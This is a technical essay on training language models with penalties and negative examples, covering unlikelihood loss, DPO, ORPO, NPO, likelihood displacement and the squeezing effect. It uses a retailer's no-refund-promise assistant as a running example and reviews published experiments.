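The candidates for lower probability at each step were all the tokens that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. Software can find these tokens by looking back through the text, so nobody had to label anything. The list is crude because it includes words that a good writer might well have used again.

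For a single unwanted token $c$, a training step of size 1 changes the score of each token as follows:

$$\Delta z_i = \begin{cases} 1 - p_i\left(1 - \alpha\dfrac{p_c}{1-p_c}\right) & \text{for the correct token} \\[2ex] -(1+\alpha)\,p_c & \text{for the unwanted token} \\[1ex] -p_i\left(1 - \alpha\dfrac{p_c}{1-p_c}\right) & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

When $\alpha = 0$, these are the changes under plain imitation. The penalty strengthens the downward push on the unwanted token and weakens the push on all the others. Once $p_c$ exceeds $1/(1+\alpha)$, the push on the others reverses, and their scores rise whether or not they make sense in the sentence.

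This token-level loss applies only to text that people wrote. The sequence-level version has the model write its own text, much as DAgger lets a learner drive. Welleck and colleagues gave the model 50 words from Wikipedia, let it generate 100 more, and penalized each generated word that belonged to a repeated sequence. They randomly mixed these updates with ordinary token-level ones, for 1,500 updates in total.

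The table shows what share of the four-word sequences in the model's continuations were duplicates. Greedy search always picks the most probable next word, while beam search keeps the ten most probable partial texts at each step.

| Training | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% |
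| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The share in human text was 0.6%. Using both penalties made predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity (*e* to the power of the average loss per token, where lower is better) from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers who compared continuations side by side found the one from the model with both penalties more natural than the imitator's in 41 of 50 cases.

A further test with GPT-2 directly compares more imitation with a penalty. Before fine-tuning, 50.6% of the four-word sequences in the model's greedy continuations were repeats. Fine-tuning it to imitate more Wikipedia text lowered this to 46.0%, and fine-tuning it with the sequence-level penalty lowered it to 4.2%. The penalized model predicted human text less well, with a perplexity of 18.5 compared with 15.8 for the model fine-tuned only to imitate.

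Penalizing random words gave some of the benefit of penalizing repeats. When Welleck and colleagues penalized a random tenth of the words their model generated, repeats under greedy search fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they penalized the actual repeats. This was probably partly because the text was so repetitive that many of the randomly chosen words were repeats. A retailer couldn't rely on random penalties to reduce refund promises, since these would be a small part of what its assistant writes.

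### Penalizing contradictions

Software can recognize a repeated phrase, but someone has to judge whether a reply contradicts an earlier one. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used conversational sentence pairs already labeled as consistent or contradictory. They started with a model trained on 2.2 billion Reddit comments and then on conversations between people with assigned personas. They trained it further with the ordinary loss on consistent pairs and, on about 110,000 contradictory pairs, an unlikelihood loss that penalized every token of the contradictory sentence.

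Before this training, the model was more likely to produce contradictions than many acceptable replies. The average perplexity of a contradictory sentence was 12.5, against 36.7 for a neutral one. Given one neutral and one contradictory sentence, the model assigned the lower perplexity to the neutral one only 18% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to shared words, since a contradiction often repeats most of the sentence it contradicts.

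After training, perplexity was 248.9 on contradictions and 39.4 on neutral sentences, and the model ranked the neutral sentence higher 78% of the time. Its perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. On full conversations the gain was smaller, from 36.8% to 69.8%.

Some of their examples are near misses. One speaker mentions 12 years of working in real estate, and a contradictory continuation says 15. The original model gave that continuation a perplexity of 3.1, slightly lower than the 3.9 for a consistent one. Training changed these to 17.6 and 3.8. In another example, training raised the perplexity of "I love running" to 226.9 after a speaker had said that he disliked running, but lowered it to 3.1 after he had said that he liked it. The penalty had therefore made the sentence's probability depend on the conversation, rather than simply making the sentence rare. An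 airline needs this if a travel certificate is correct for one customer and forbidden for another.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The original model was not trained on any of the labeled pairs, so part of the improvement may come from the consistent examples rather than the penalty. Li and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to sentences they supplied, and a model can rank such sentences well but still write contradictions of its own.

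### A penalty on the near miss

The four replies to the customer with the smashed parcel show how penalizing one output affects the others. If each reply has its own independent score, one step of the unlikelihood loss on the near miss C, with no imitation, lowers C's probability from 0.30 to 0.22 and raises that of the permitted reply A from 0.30 to 0.34, as the retailer would hope.

But A and C share features. With an overlap of 0.8, 80% of any direct change to one reply's score also applies to the other's. The penalty directly lowers C's score by 0.30, which lowers A's by 0.24. The direct increase in A's score is only 0.13, so A's score falls by 0.11 overall. The table shows the probabilities after one step, all with an overlap of 0.8.

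| Reply | Before | Penalty on C only | Imitation of A only | Both, $\alpha = 1$ | Both, $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (permitted, imitated) | 0.300 | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.386 | 0.323 |
| B (permitted) | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.245 |
| C (near miss, forbidden) | 0.300 | 0.259 | 0.326 | 0.290 | 0.188 |
| D (irrelevant) | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.245 |

Training with the penalty alone makes the best reply, A, less likely and the irrelevant reply, D ("Our stores open at nine"), more likely. After four steps, A has a probability of 0.22 and D has 0.31. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the promise in C, so the freed probability goes to the replies least like C. B gains as much probability as D, but only because B also has nothing in common with C in this example.

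Adding imitation solves much of the problem. After one step with $\alpha = 1$, the two losses together raise the probability of A and lower that of C slightly, whereas imitation alone raised C. With $\alpha = 4$ they lower C much further, but D rises again, and at $\alpha = 5$ even A would fall slightly. More training helps at both $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 4$. After four steps, C is at 0.22 and 0.12 respectively, compared with 0.29 under imitation alone, and A is above 0.55 in both cases.

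Near misses cause another problem for losses that work token by token. A loss that penalizes every token of C also penalizes the harmless opening that C shares with A, "I have sent your request to billing, who will". It penalizes this opening most strongly, because the downward push on an unwanted token is proportional to the token's probability. If "to" has a probability of 0.98 after "request" and "approve" has a probability of 0.30 after "will", the push on "to" is more than three times as large.

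If the trainer imitates A and penalizes C equally often, each shared token has the loss $-\log p - \alpha \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, training therefore pushes the probability of each of the nine shared words toward one half, so the probability of the whole opening falls toward 0.2%. The promise becomes rare because the model has nearly stopped mentioning billing. Real training may stop well short of that point, and Li and colleagues penalized whole sentences with little increase in overall perplexity. But a retailer with pairs like A and C would do better to penalize only the words where the two differ.

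### Losses that compare two replies

A contrastive loss avoids this trouble with shared openings. Along with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$, DPO uses a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, called the reference model. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

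where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant, often 0.1. The bracket measures how far the model has moved toward the preferred reply and away from the rejected one since training began. One training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,(1-a)\,\bigl[\nabla \log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log P_\theta(y^- \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $a$ is the current value of the $\sigma$ term. It begins at one half and approaches one as the replies separate. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push has dropped to a tenth of its initial strength once the bracket reaches 30.

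Tokens in a shared opening add the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancel out, so training acts only on the tokens from the point where the replies diverge. In the four-reply example, DPO raises the score of A and lowers the score of C by equal amounts, and leaves B and D unchanged. An overlap of 0.8 makes both changes a fifth as large but doesn't reverse either.

ORPO needs no reference model. It adds a comparison to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred reply:

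$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar{P}(y)}{1-\bar{P}(y)}$$

Here $\bar{P}(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, which keeps long replies from having tiny values. Hong and colleagues chose odds because a plain ratio of probabilities would require too sharp a contrast from a model that is still learning the task. If the preferred reply averages 0.75 per token, the odds ratio reaches 9 when the rejected reply averages 0.25, but the probability ratio reaches 9 only when the rejected reply falls to about 0.08.

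The direction of the ORPO comparison term is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{odds}(y^+)/\text{odds}(y^-)}\left[\frac{\nabla \log \bar{P}(y^+)}{1-\bar{P}(y^+)} - \frac{\nabla \log \bar{P}(y^-)}{1-\bar{P}(y^-)}\right]$$

The first factor shrinks as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, like $1-a$ in DPO. The denominators inside the bracket amplify the update when a reply is probable, since $1/(1-\bar{P})$ is largest when $\bar{P}$ is near one, although Hong and colleagues describe the reverse. This adds an extra push against rejected replies that are still likely under the model, which is useful for a prohibition.

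SFT had made both preferred and rejected replies more likely. On the same model and data, ORPO made rejected replies less likely and kept preferred ones about as likely as SFT did. On one of the two datasets, a reward model scored ORPO's answers above DPO's 71% of the time for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but only 42% of the time for one with 125 million.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which researchers developed to make models forget particular training data, drops the preferred reply from the DPO formula altogether:

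$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

NPO's gradient equals that of the reversed cross-entropy loss multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is one at the start of training and approaches zero as the reply becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, so the gradient shrinks instead of pushing the probability down indefinitely. But like any penalty without a preferred output, NPO does not specify which outputs should become more likely. One step of size 1 on C, with an overlap of 0.8, lowers the probability of C to 0.21 and of A to 0.25, and raises that of D to 0.27.

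| Loss | Data | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | Unwanted tokens or outputs, usually with good examples, which may answer other prompts | Nothing |
| DPO | A preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt | The reference model |
| ORPO | A preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt | Nothing |
| NPO | Forbidden outputs only | The reference model |

For the retailer, data is easiest to collect for unlikelihood and NPO, since a clerk can gather bad promises without writing a good answer to each. None of the four losses holds the probability of a good reply fixed. ORPO and unlikelihood with good examples reward a high probability for the good reply, but DPO depends only on the relative probability of the two replies. If the probability of A fell from 0.30 to 0.03 while that of C fell from 0.30 to 0.001, the DPO loss would still improve.

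### Likelihood displacement

In practice, the loss can improve while the preferred replies become less probable on average. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to replies that are just as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on small models, long replies, or large and varied datasets. Razin and colleagues used a simple experiment to show that it can happen without any of these. They gave models a statement to agree or disagree with in a single token, fine-tuned them on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was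 among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "No" and "Never".

This can happen because outputs share features. A DPO step changes an output's score in proportion to its overlap with the preferred output minus its overlap with the rejected one. If "No" is preferred to "Never", its score rises only a little because the two are similar. An output unlike "Never" can gain more, even if it has nothing in common with "No".

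Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.60, "Yes" 0.30 and "Never" 0.10. Let the overlap be 0.8 between "No" and "Never", −0.5 between "Yes" and "Never", and zero between "Yes" and "No". A step of strength 1 raises the score of "No" by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, lowers the score of "Never" by 0.2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.56 for "No", 0.38 for "Yes" and 0.06 for "Never". The loss has improved because "No" is now nine times as likely as "Never", up from six times, but the model also agrees with the statement more often.

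For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers from which it computes the scores of the next token. If $h^+$ is the sum of these lists over the preferred reply and $h^-$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = h^+ \cdot h^- - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the two replies are more similar and should lead to more displacement. They divided a preference dataset into groups of 512 pairs by this score and trained on each group separately. The groups' ranking by score exactly matched their ranking by displacement, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred replies became more probable. Earlier researchers had suspected that the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other mattered, but it barely predicted displacement.

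They then tried to make two models better at refusing unsafe requests. For each request, a model wrote two replies, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or not, with refusals preferred. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both replies were refusals, and the pair only trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

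The retailer could make the same mistake by pairing two replies that both avoid a promise and marking the warmer one as preferred. In the refusal data, pairs of one compliant reply and one violation tended to have lower similarity scores and caused fewer problems. Near misses are harder because the two replies are similar by design. Having few edits between two replies didn't predict displacement, which is reassuring, but the model's embeddings of "decide on" and "approve" might still be close, so the retailer would have to measure the similarity of its own pairs.

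### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland found another way that good replies can lose probability. During DPO, they tracked various replies similar to the preferred and rejected ones, and none became more probable. They traced this to how softmax responds when training pushes a reply's probability down.

When the reversed cross-entropy loss pushes down an output with probability $p_c$, that output's score falls by $1 - p_c$, and every other score rises by its own probability. Likely outputs therefore get a large boost and unlikely ones almost none. Suppose the model answers a message with a stock phrase 80% of the time, with A 15%, with B 4% and with a promise 1%, and that their scores are independent. One step against the promise gives:

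| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stock phrase | 80% | 89.0% |
| A (permitted) | 15% | 8.7% |
| B (permitted) | 4% | 2.1% |
| Promise | 1% | 0.2% |

The promise's probability fell by less than one percentage point, while the two good replies lost about eight points in total. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, because the penalty squeezes probability into the output that was already most likely. They proved for a simple classifier that the penalized output always loses probability and the most likely other output always gains it. The effect tends to be worse when a few outputs already hold most of the probability, as in a pretrained model, and when the penalized output was already unlikely.

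The unlikelihood loss would hardly change any of these numbers, since its push on an output with a probability of 1% is only 0.01. DPO lacks this protection. Its pushes cancel while two replies share the same opening, but once they diverge, it pushes down each token of the rejected reply with a strength that depends on the gap between the replies, not on how rare the token already is. The effect is therefore strongest when the pairs come from people or another model, whose wording the trained model would seldom use. Pairs the model wrote itself are safer because they were already fairly likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also traces the problem, in models that handle images and text, to "easy negatives", rejected replies that the model was already unlikely to produce. It argues that the cause is a failure to limit their influence, not preference training itself.

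This is a reason not to train a prohibition by penalizing promises the assistant would never have made. A retailer that trains against thousands of bad replies downloaded from other companies may harm its assistant's good replies more than it reduces the assistant's promises. Promises the assistant itself writes in response to tempting prompts are better training material.

The squeezing effect in Ren and Sutherland's classifier can't explain everything Razin and colleagues saw, although some researchers use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. In the OLMo-1B experiment, "No" was by far the most likely answer before training, so squeezing alone should have made it even more likely. Instead, its probability collapsed, and the collapse depended on its similarity to "Never".

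### Remedies

The obvious remedy for displacement is to add the SFT loss on the preferred reply to the DPO loss. This prevented the drop in the refusal experiment, but Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by using plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, and keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. DPO also worked on a separate set of pairs written by various other models and labeled by people.

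Afanasyev and Iov (2026) proposed *SLIME*, a loss with separate terms for the preferred reply, the rejected reply and the gap between them. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred reply, and has a tenth of the weight of the third. The second is meant to keep the probabilities of the rejected reply's tokens from collapsing, on the grounds that even a bad reply contains a lot of good grammar and valid reasoning. The third raises the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one until the gap reaches 1.5, after which it has no further effect.

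They fine-tuned three small models on part of a general preference dataset and then trained them on the rest with each loss. MT-Bench is a score from 1 to 10 that a judge model gives to answers in short conversations. Arena-Hard is the percentage of difficult requests on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed competitor's.

| Model | MT-Bench: SFT | DPO | SLIME | Arena-Hard: SFT | DPO | SLIME |
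|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56 | 4.92 | 5.49 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.93 | 32.1 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 | 5.15 | 6.15 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

SLIME scored higher than DPO in five of the six comparisons, although the difference on Arena-Hard for Qwen3-4B is well within the margin of error. Removing the imitation term from the Gemma3-4B version cut its MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. This fits the idea that DPO performs worse because it lowers the probability of good replies, but Afanasyev and Iov report only benchmark scores, not the probabilities.

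SLIME also wasn't designed for prohibitions, and its second term could work against one. With the paper's settings, the term starts to matter when a rejected token's probability falls below about 0.29, and it grows steeply as the probability falls further. This keeps "your" and "billing" in a rejected promise from becoming too unlikely, but it does the same for "approve". A retailer that wants "approve" to be nearly impossible at that point in a reply would have to exempt it from the term.

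*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes how each training update is calculated. Its analysis found that pushing down an output's probability makes a model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The paper's method, logits-SAM, first shifts the last layer's weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the update there, and then applies it to the original weights. This slows the growth of errors in the sharply curved directions and adds only 2–3% to the training time.

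They repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT and measured refusals on held-out requests:

| Training | Refusal rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 72.3% |
| DPO | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 78.5% |
| DPO on filtered pairs with logits-SAM | 87.7% |

Each of these rates corresponds to a whole number of refusals out of 65, so plain DPO probably lost only one refusal and logits-SAM alone probably gained two. The gain from combining logits-SAM with filtering is more convincing, and the rates on the larger set of training requests follow the same order. Plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests by about 4 points in Luo and colleagues' experiment, compared with about 26 points for the same model in the original experiment, so the severity of displacement evidently depends on the details of training as well as on the data.

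### How far a penalty spreads

These remedies protect good replies from a penalty. The retailer also needs the penalty to reach bad replies that nobody listed, which would happen through the same overlap that lowers A's score. For example, the unlisted promise "You'll see the money back on your card by Friday" might be rare, overlap with C by only 0.1 and have nothing in common with A. When the unlikelihood loss penalizes C, theTEMP score of this promise falls by 0.03, while that of the permitted reply A falls by 0.11. After the scores are converted back to probabilities, A has lost 6% of its probability and the unlisted promise has gained 2%.

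The numbers would be reversed in a model whose features grouped replies by what they commit the company to. The promise about Friday would then overlap strongly with C and become less likely along with it, while A would be mostly unaffected. A penalty targets one output, or one word in one context, and its effect on other outputs depends on what the model already treats as similar. The contradiction experiments are encouraging because the penalty's effect on "I love running" depended on what the speaker had said before, though the test sentences were much like the training ones. In the refusal experiments, by contrast, penalizing some refusals also made others less likely.

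## Experiments comparing permitted examples, forbidden examples and both

The effect of a penalty depends on what a particular model treats as similar, so the retailer can't determine by reasoning alone whether its clerks should write more good replies or collect bad ones. Researchers have tested this by training the same model on permitted examples, on forbidden examples and on both. Most used exam questions or mathematics problems, because software can check the answers, and fewer used harmful requests.

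### Likra, a model with two heads

Hamdan and Yuret wanted to vary the number of negative examples without changing anything else. They fine-tuned two versions of one model separately and called them heads. The positive head learned to produce correct answers and the negative head learned to produce wrong ones, both through ordinary SFT. The combined model, Likra (from "likelihood ratio"), gives each option *a* in a multiple-choice question *q* the score

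$$\text{score}(a) = \log P_{+}(a \mid q) - \log P_{-}(a \mid q)$$

and picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the positive head gives "salt water" a log-probability of −5 and "table salt" one of −6 when the question is which substance is a compound. On its own, it would choose wrongly. If the negative head gives them −5 and −9, the scores are 0 and 3, and Likra chooses "table salt".

The main experiment used Mistral-7B and the ARC-Challenge benchmark, a set of grade-school science questions. Before training, the model answered 60% of the 1,172 test questions correctly. SFT on 6,615 questions with their correct answers raised this to 66%. Adding a negative head, trained on a randomly chosen wrong option for each question, raised it to 81%.

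Most of the improvement came between 64 and 256 negative examples. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points with only eight more training updates, while doubling the number of positive examples added less than one point on average. The positive training was hardly necessary, since comparing the negative head with the original model gave a similar learning curve. The model can't have learned much science from so few wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that it already had the knowledge, and that the negative examples helped it separate true answers from plausible ones.

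They also varied the kind of wrong answer. For the question about compounds, one negative head learned from "salt water", another from a wrong answer to a different science question ("reduce the energy requirements"), and a third from unrelated text ("is playing the piano"). More plausible wrong answers helped more, as expected from Winston's lessons, but even the unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%. A head trained on such text may learn to ignore the question, so that subtracting its score removes the advantage of common phrases. Part of Likra's gain may therefore not come from learning about errors.

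Hamdan and Yuret measured how training each head changed the probability of different answers to the test questions. Training the positive head made correct answers more likely and unrelated text less likely, but it barely changed the probability of the most plausible wrong answers. Training the negative head made plausible wrong answers much more likely. It also made correct answers less likely, although the fine-tuning data for that head included no correct answers.

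This is good evidence that SFT on correct answers can leave near misses almost as likely as before, but weaker evidence about how to stop a model from producing them. Likra can't easily write text, and the experiment didn't train any model to avoid wrong answers. A retailer could use the method to check drafts by training one model on staff replies and another on refund promises, then flagging any draft to which the second model assigns a relatively high probability.

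*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses a similar contrast between two models to protect fine-tuning from harmful content in the training data. Its negative model learned from unsafe replies. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded 14.3% of the time with 2,500 unsafe replies, 15.1% with 500 and 19.8% with 250, so 500 replies worked nearly as well as 2,500.

### Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones

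In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. For mathematics, a program typically compares each final answer with the known correct one and gives a reward of +1 or −1. Training then makes the solutions with the right answer more likely and the others less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a model only to make its correct solutions more likely, which they called positive sample reinforcement, and another only to make its wrong solutions less likely, which they called negative sample reinforcement.

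They measured the results with Pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of a model's eight answers are correct, Pass@1 is 25% and Pass@4 is about 79%. Pass@1 measures how reliable a single answer is, while Pass@256 measures whether the model can find a solution in 256 attempts.

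The table gives the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each. PPO and GRPO are standard algorithms that train the model on both correct and incorrect solutions. The weighted mix also uses both, but gives the correct solutions a tenth of the weight.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
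| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, weighted mix | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Penalizing wrong solutions without rewarding correct ones improved Pass@1 almost as much as full reinforcement learning. Training on correct solutions also improved Pass@1, but it lowered Pass@256 on all three tests. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 6.6 points at Pass@256 is just two problems, which is weaker evidence than the drop on MATH.

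With unlimited attempts at each problem, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones would push the model in the same direction, because every answer is right or wrong and raising the probability of a right answer lowers the probability of a wrong one by the same amount. With only eight attempts, the two methods have different effects. Rewarding the correct solutions that came up takes probability from every other solution, including correct ones that didn't come up. Penalizing the wrong solutions shifts probability to other solutions the model was already likely to produce.

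Zhu and colleagues found one serious weakness in the negative-only method. After hundreds of updates, performance declined noticeably, while the weighted mix stayed stable.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, made a similar comparison and tested how well the results carried over to new conditions. They started from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. On four tests outside the training domain, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1 after training on wrong solutions only, 44.9 after training on both and 44.1 after training on correct ones only. With noise added to the prompts of two mathematics tests, the averages were 45.4, 42.4 and 39.7. Correct solutions mattered more for fitting the training data. These results on new conditions would favor negative examples for teaching a prohibition, which has to hold in situations unlike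 the training data, but the conditions were still mostly mathematical.

### When penalizing wrong answers fails

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either kind of solution alone helped, but training on both helped more. Negative-only training matched full reinforcement learning on Pass@32 but did not exceed it.

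The other two models did worse. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained only on correct solutions, it learned to guess answers without working through the problem. When it was trained only on wrong ones, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse when trained on either kind of solution alone. Mu and colleagues had found that training the same model only on wrong solutions worked about as well as training it on both kinds. The two groups used different problems and training settings, so the result evidently depends on more than the model.

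Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mirage or Method?* that negative-only training works when a model is already good at the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles. The table shows some of their scores, including those on two sets of puzzles, SynLogic and the logic part of KOR-Bench.

| Model and test | Before | Both | Correct only | Wrong only |
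|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

The models could hardly solve the puzzles at first, and training on correct answers improved their performance greatly, while training on wrong ones didn't improve it at all. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers to a puzzle, only one of which is right. Eliminating one wrong answer raises the probability of the right one from 1% to just 1.01%, whereas a lucky correct attempt gives the model an answer to repeat. If the model is undecided between only two answers, eliminating the wrong one leaves the right one.

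The proposed rule doesn't fit every result. Wu and colleagues also classify Llama as weak in mathematics, yet it gained slightly more on MATH500 from wrong solutions than from correct ones. Qwen had probably seen many of the MATH500 problems before, because when given the first 80% of a problem, it completed the rest word for word 40% of the time. But memorization can't fully explain the gains, because negative-only training also raised Llama's score from 60.4 to 67.2 on a set of problems that neither model could reproduce.

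### Imitating only correct answers

The penalty may be unnecessary if training on correct answers is more reliable in unfamiliar domains. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested a simple method called RAFT in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. The model writes four solutions to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model imitates the rest. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. An improved version, RAFT++, corrects for changes in the model between writing the solutions and learning from them, and limits the size of each update.

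The table shows average scores on three mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT (correct solutions only) | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (correct solutions only) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO (both) | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO (both) | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO. On the Qwen model it also beat DPO, which scored 48.8 even though it used fresh pairs of the model's own solutions. The model improved faster at first when it learned by imitation with RAFT++, but its answers soon became less varied and GRPO overtook RAFT++.

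Xiong and colleagues also found that when all of a model's attempts at a problem were wrong, training on them could significantly lower performance. GRPO ignores such problems because it compares each attempt with the average of its group. Ignoring them accounted for most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler algorithm. The researchers suggest that penalizing a whole solution for a wrong final answer is too coarse, because much of the solution may be sound. Penalizing a whole reply for promising a refund can have the same problem if the rest of the reply is good.

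These results are the best evidence that imitation can rival training with penalties. But unlike SFT on staff replies, RAFT uses permitted examples that the model wrote itself, so they cover the situations it gets into, and a reliable judge has rejected the wrong ones. The retailer would have the assistant draft several answers to the customer with the smashed parcel and train it to imitate only those without a promise. The forbidden drafts would never enter the loss, but someone would still have to recognize them.

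### Comparisons on safety data

In *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of training on harmful requests. They had LLaMA2-13B, a model without safety training, write 16,020 requests and answer each one once safely and once in a deliberately toxic way. Their method, PT-ALIGN, trains a model to imitate the safe reply and applies an unlikelihood loss to the toxic one, starting at the first word where the two differ. KTO, one of the alternatives, trains on individual replies labeled desirable or undesirable.

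All the trained versions in the table used the same requests. A separate model rated how harmful the written replies were, and the last two columns come from multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Harm score (lower is better) | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.21 | 74.1% | 81.4% |
| Safe replies only, SFT | 0.43 | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| Safe and toxic replies, PT-ALIGN | 0.30 | 98.3% | 81.4% |
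| Safe and toxic replies, KTO | 0.44 | 89.7% | 78.0% |
| Safe and toxic replies, DPO | 1.12 | 77.6% | 79.7% |

Safe replies alone produced most of the improvement in safety. Adding toxic replies lowered the harm score a little further and appeared to restore the helpfulness lost in SFT, though the percentages correspond to a gain of only three questions, from 45 to 48 correct out of 59. The gain also depended on giving the penalty a weight of 0.4. With weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0, helpfulness was between 76.3% and 78.0%, and harmlessness was lower than with SFT alone. Xu and colleagues didn't report how well the model trained only on safe replies withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

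Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report that imitation succeeded after three attempts with DPO had failed to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one DPO attempt, the training measure of the gap between preferred and rejected replies reached a perfect 1.0, but the replies the model wrote did not change.

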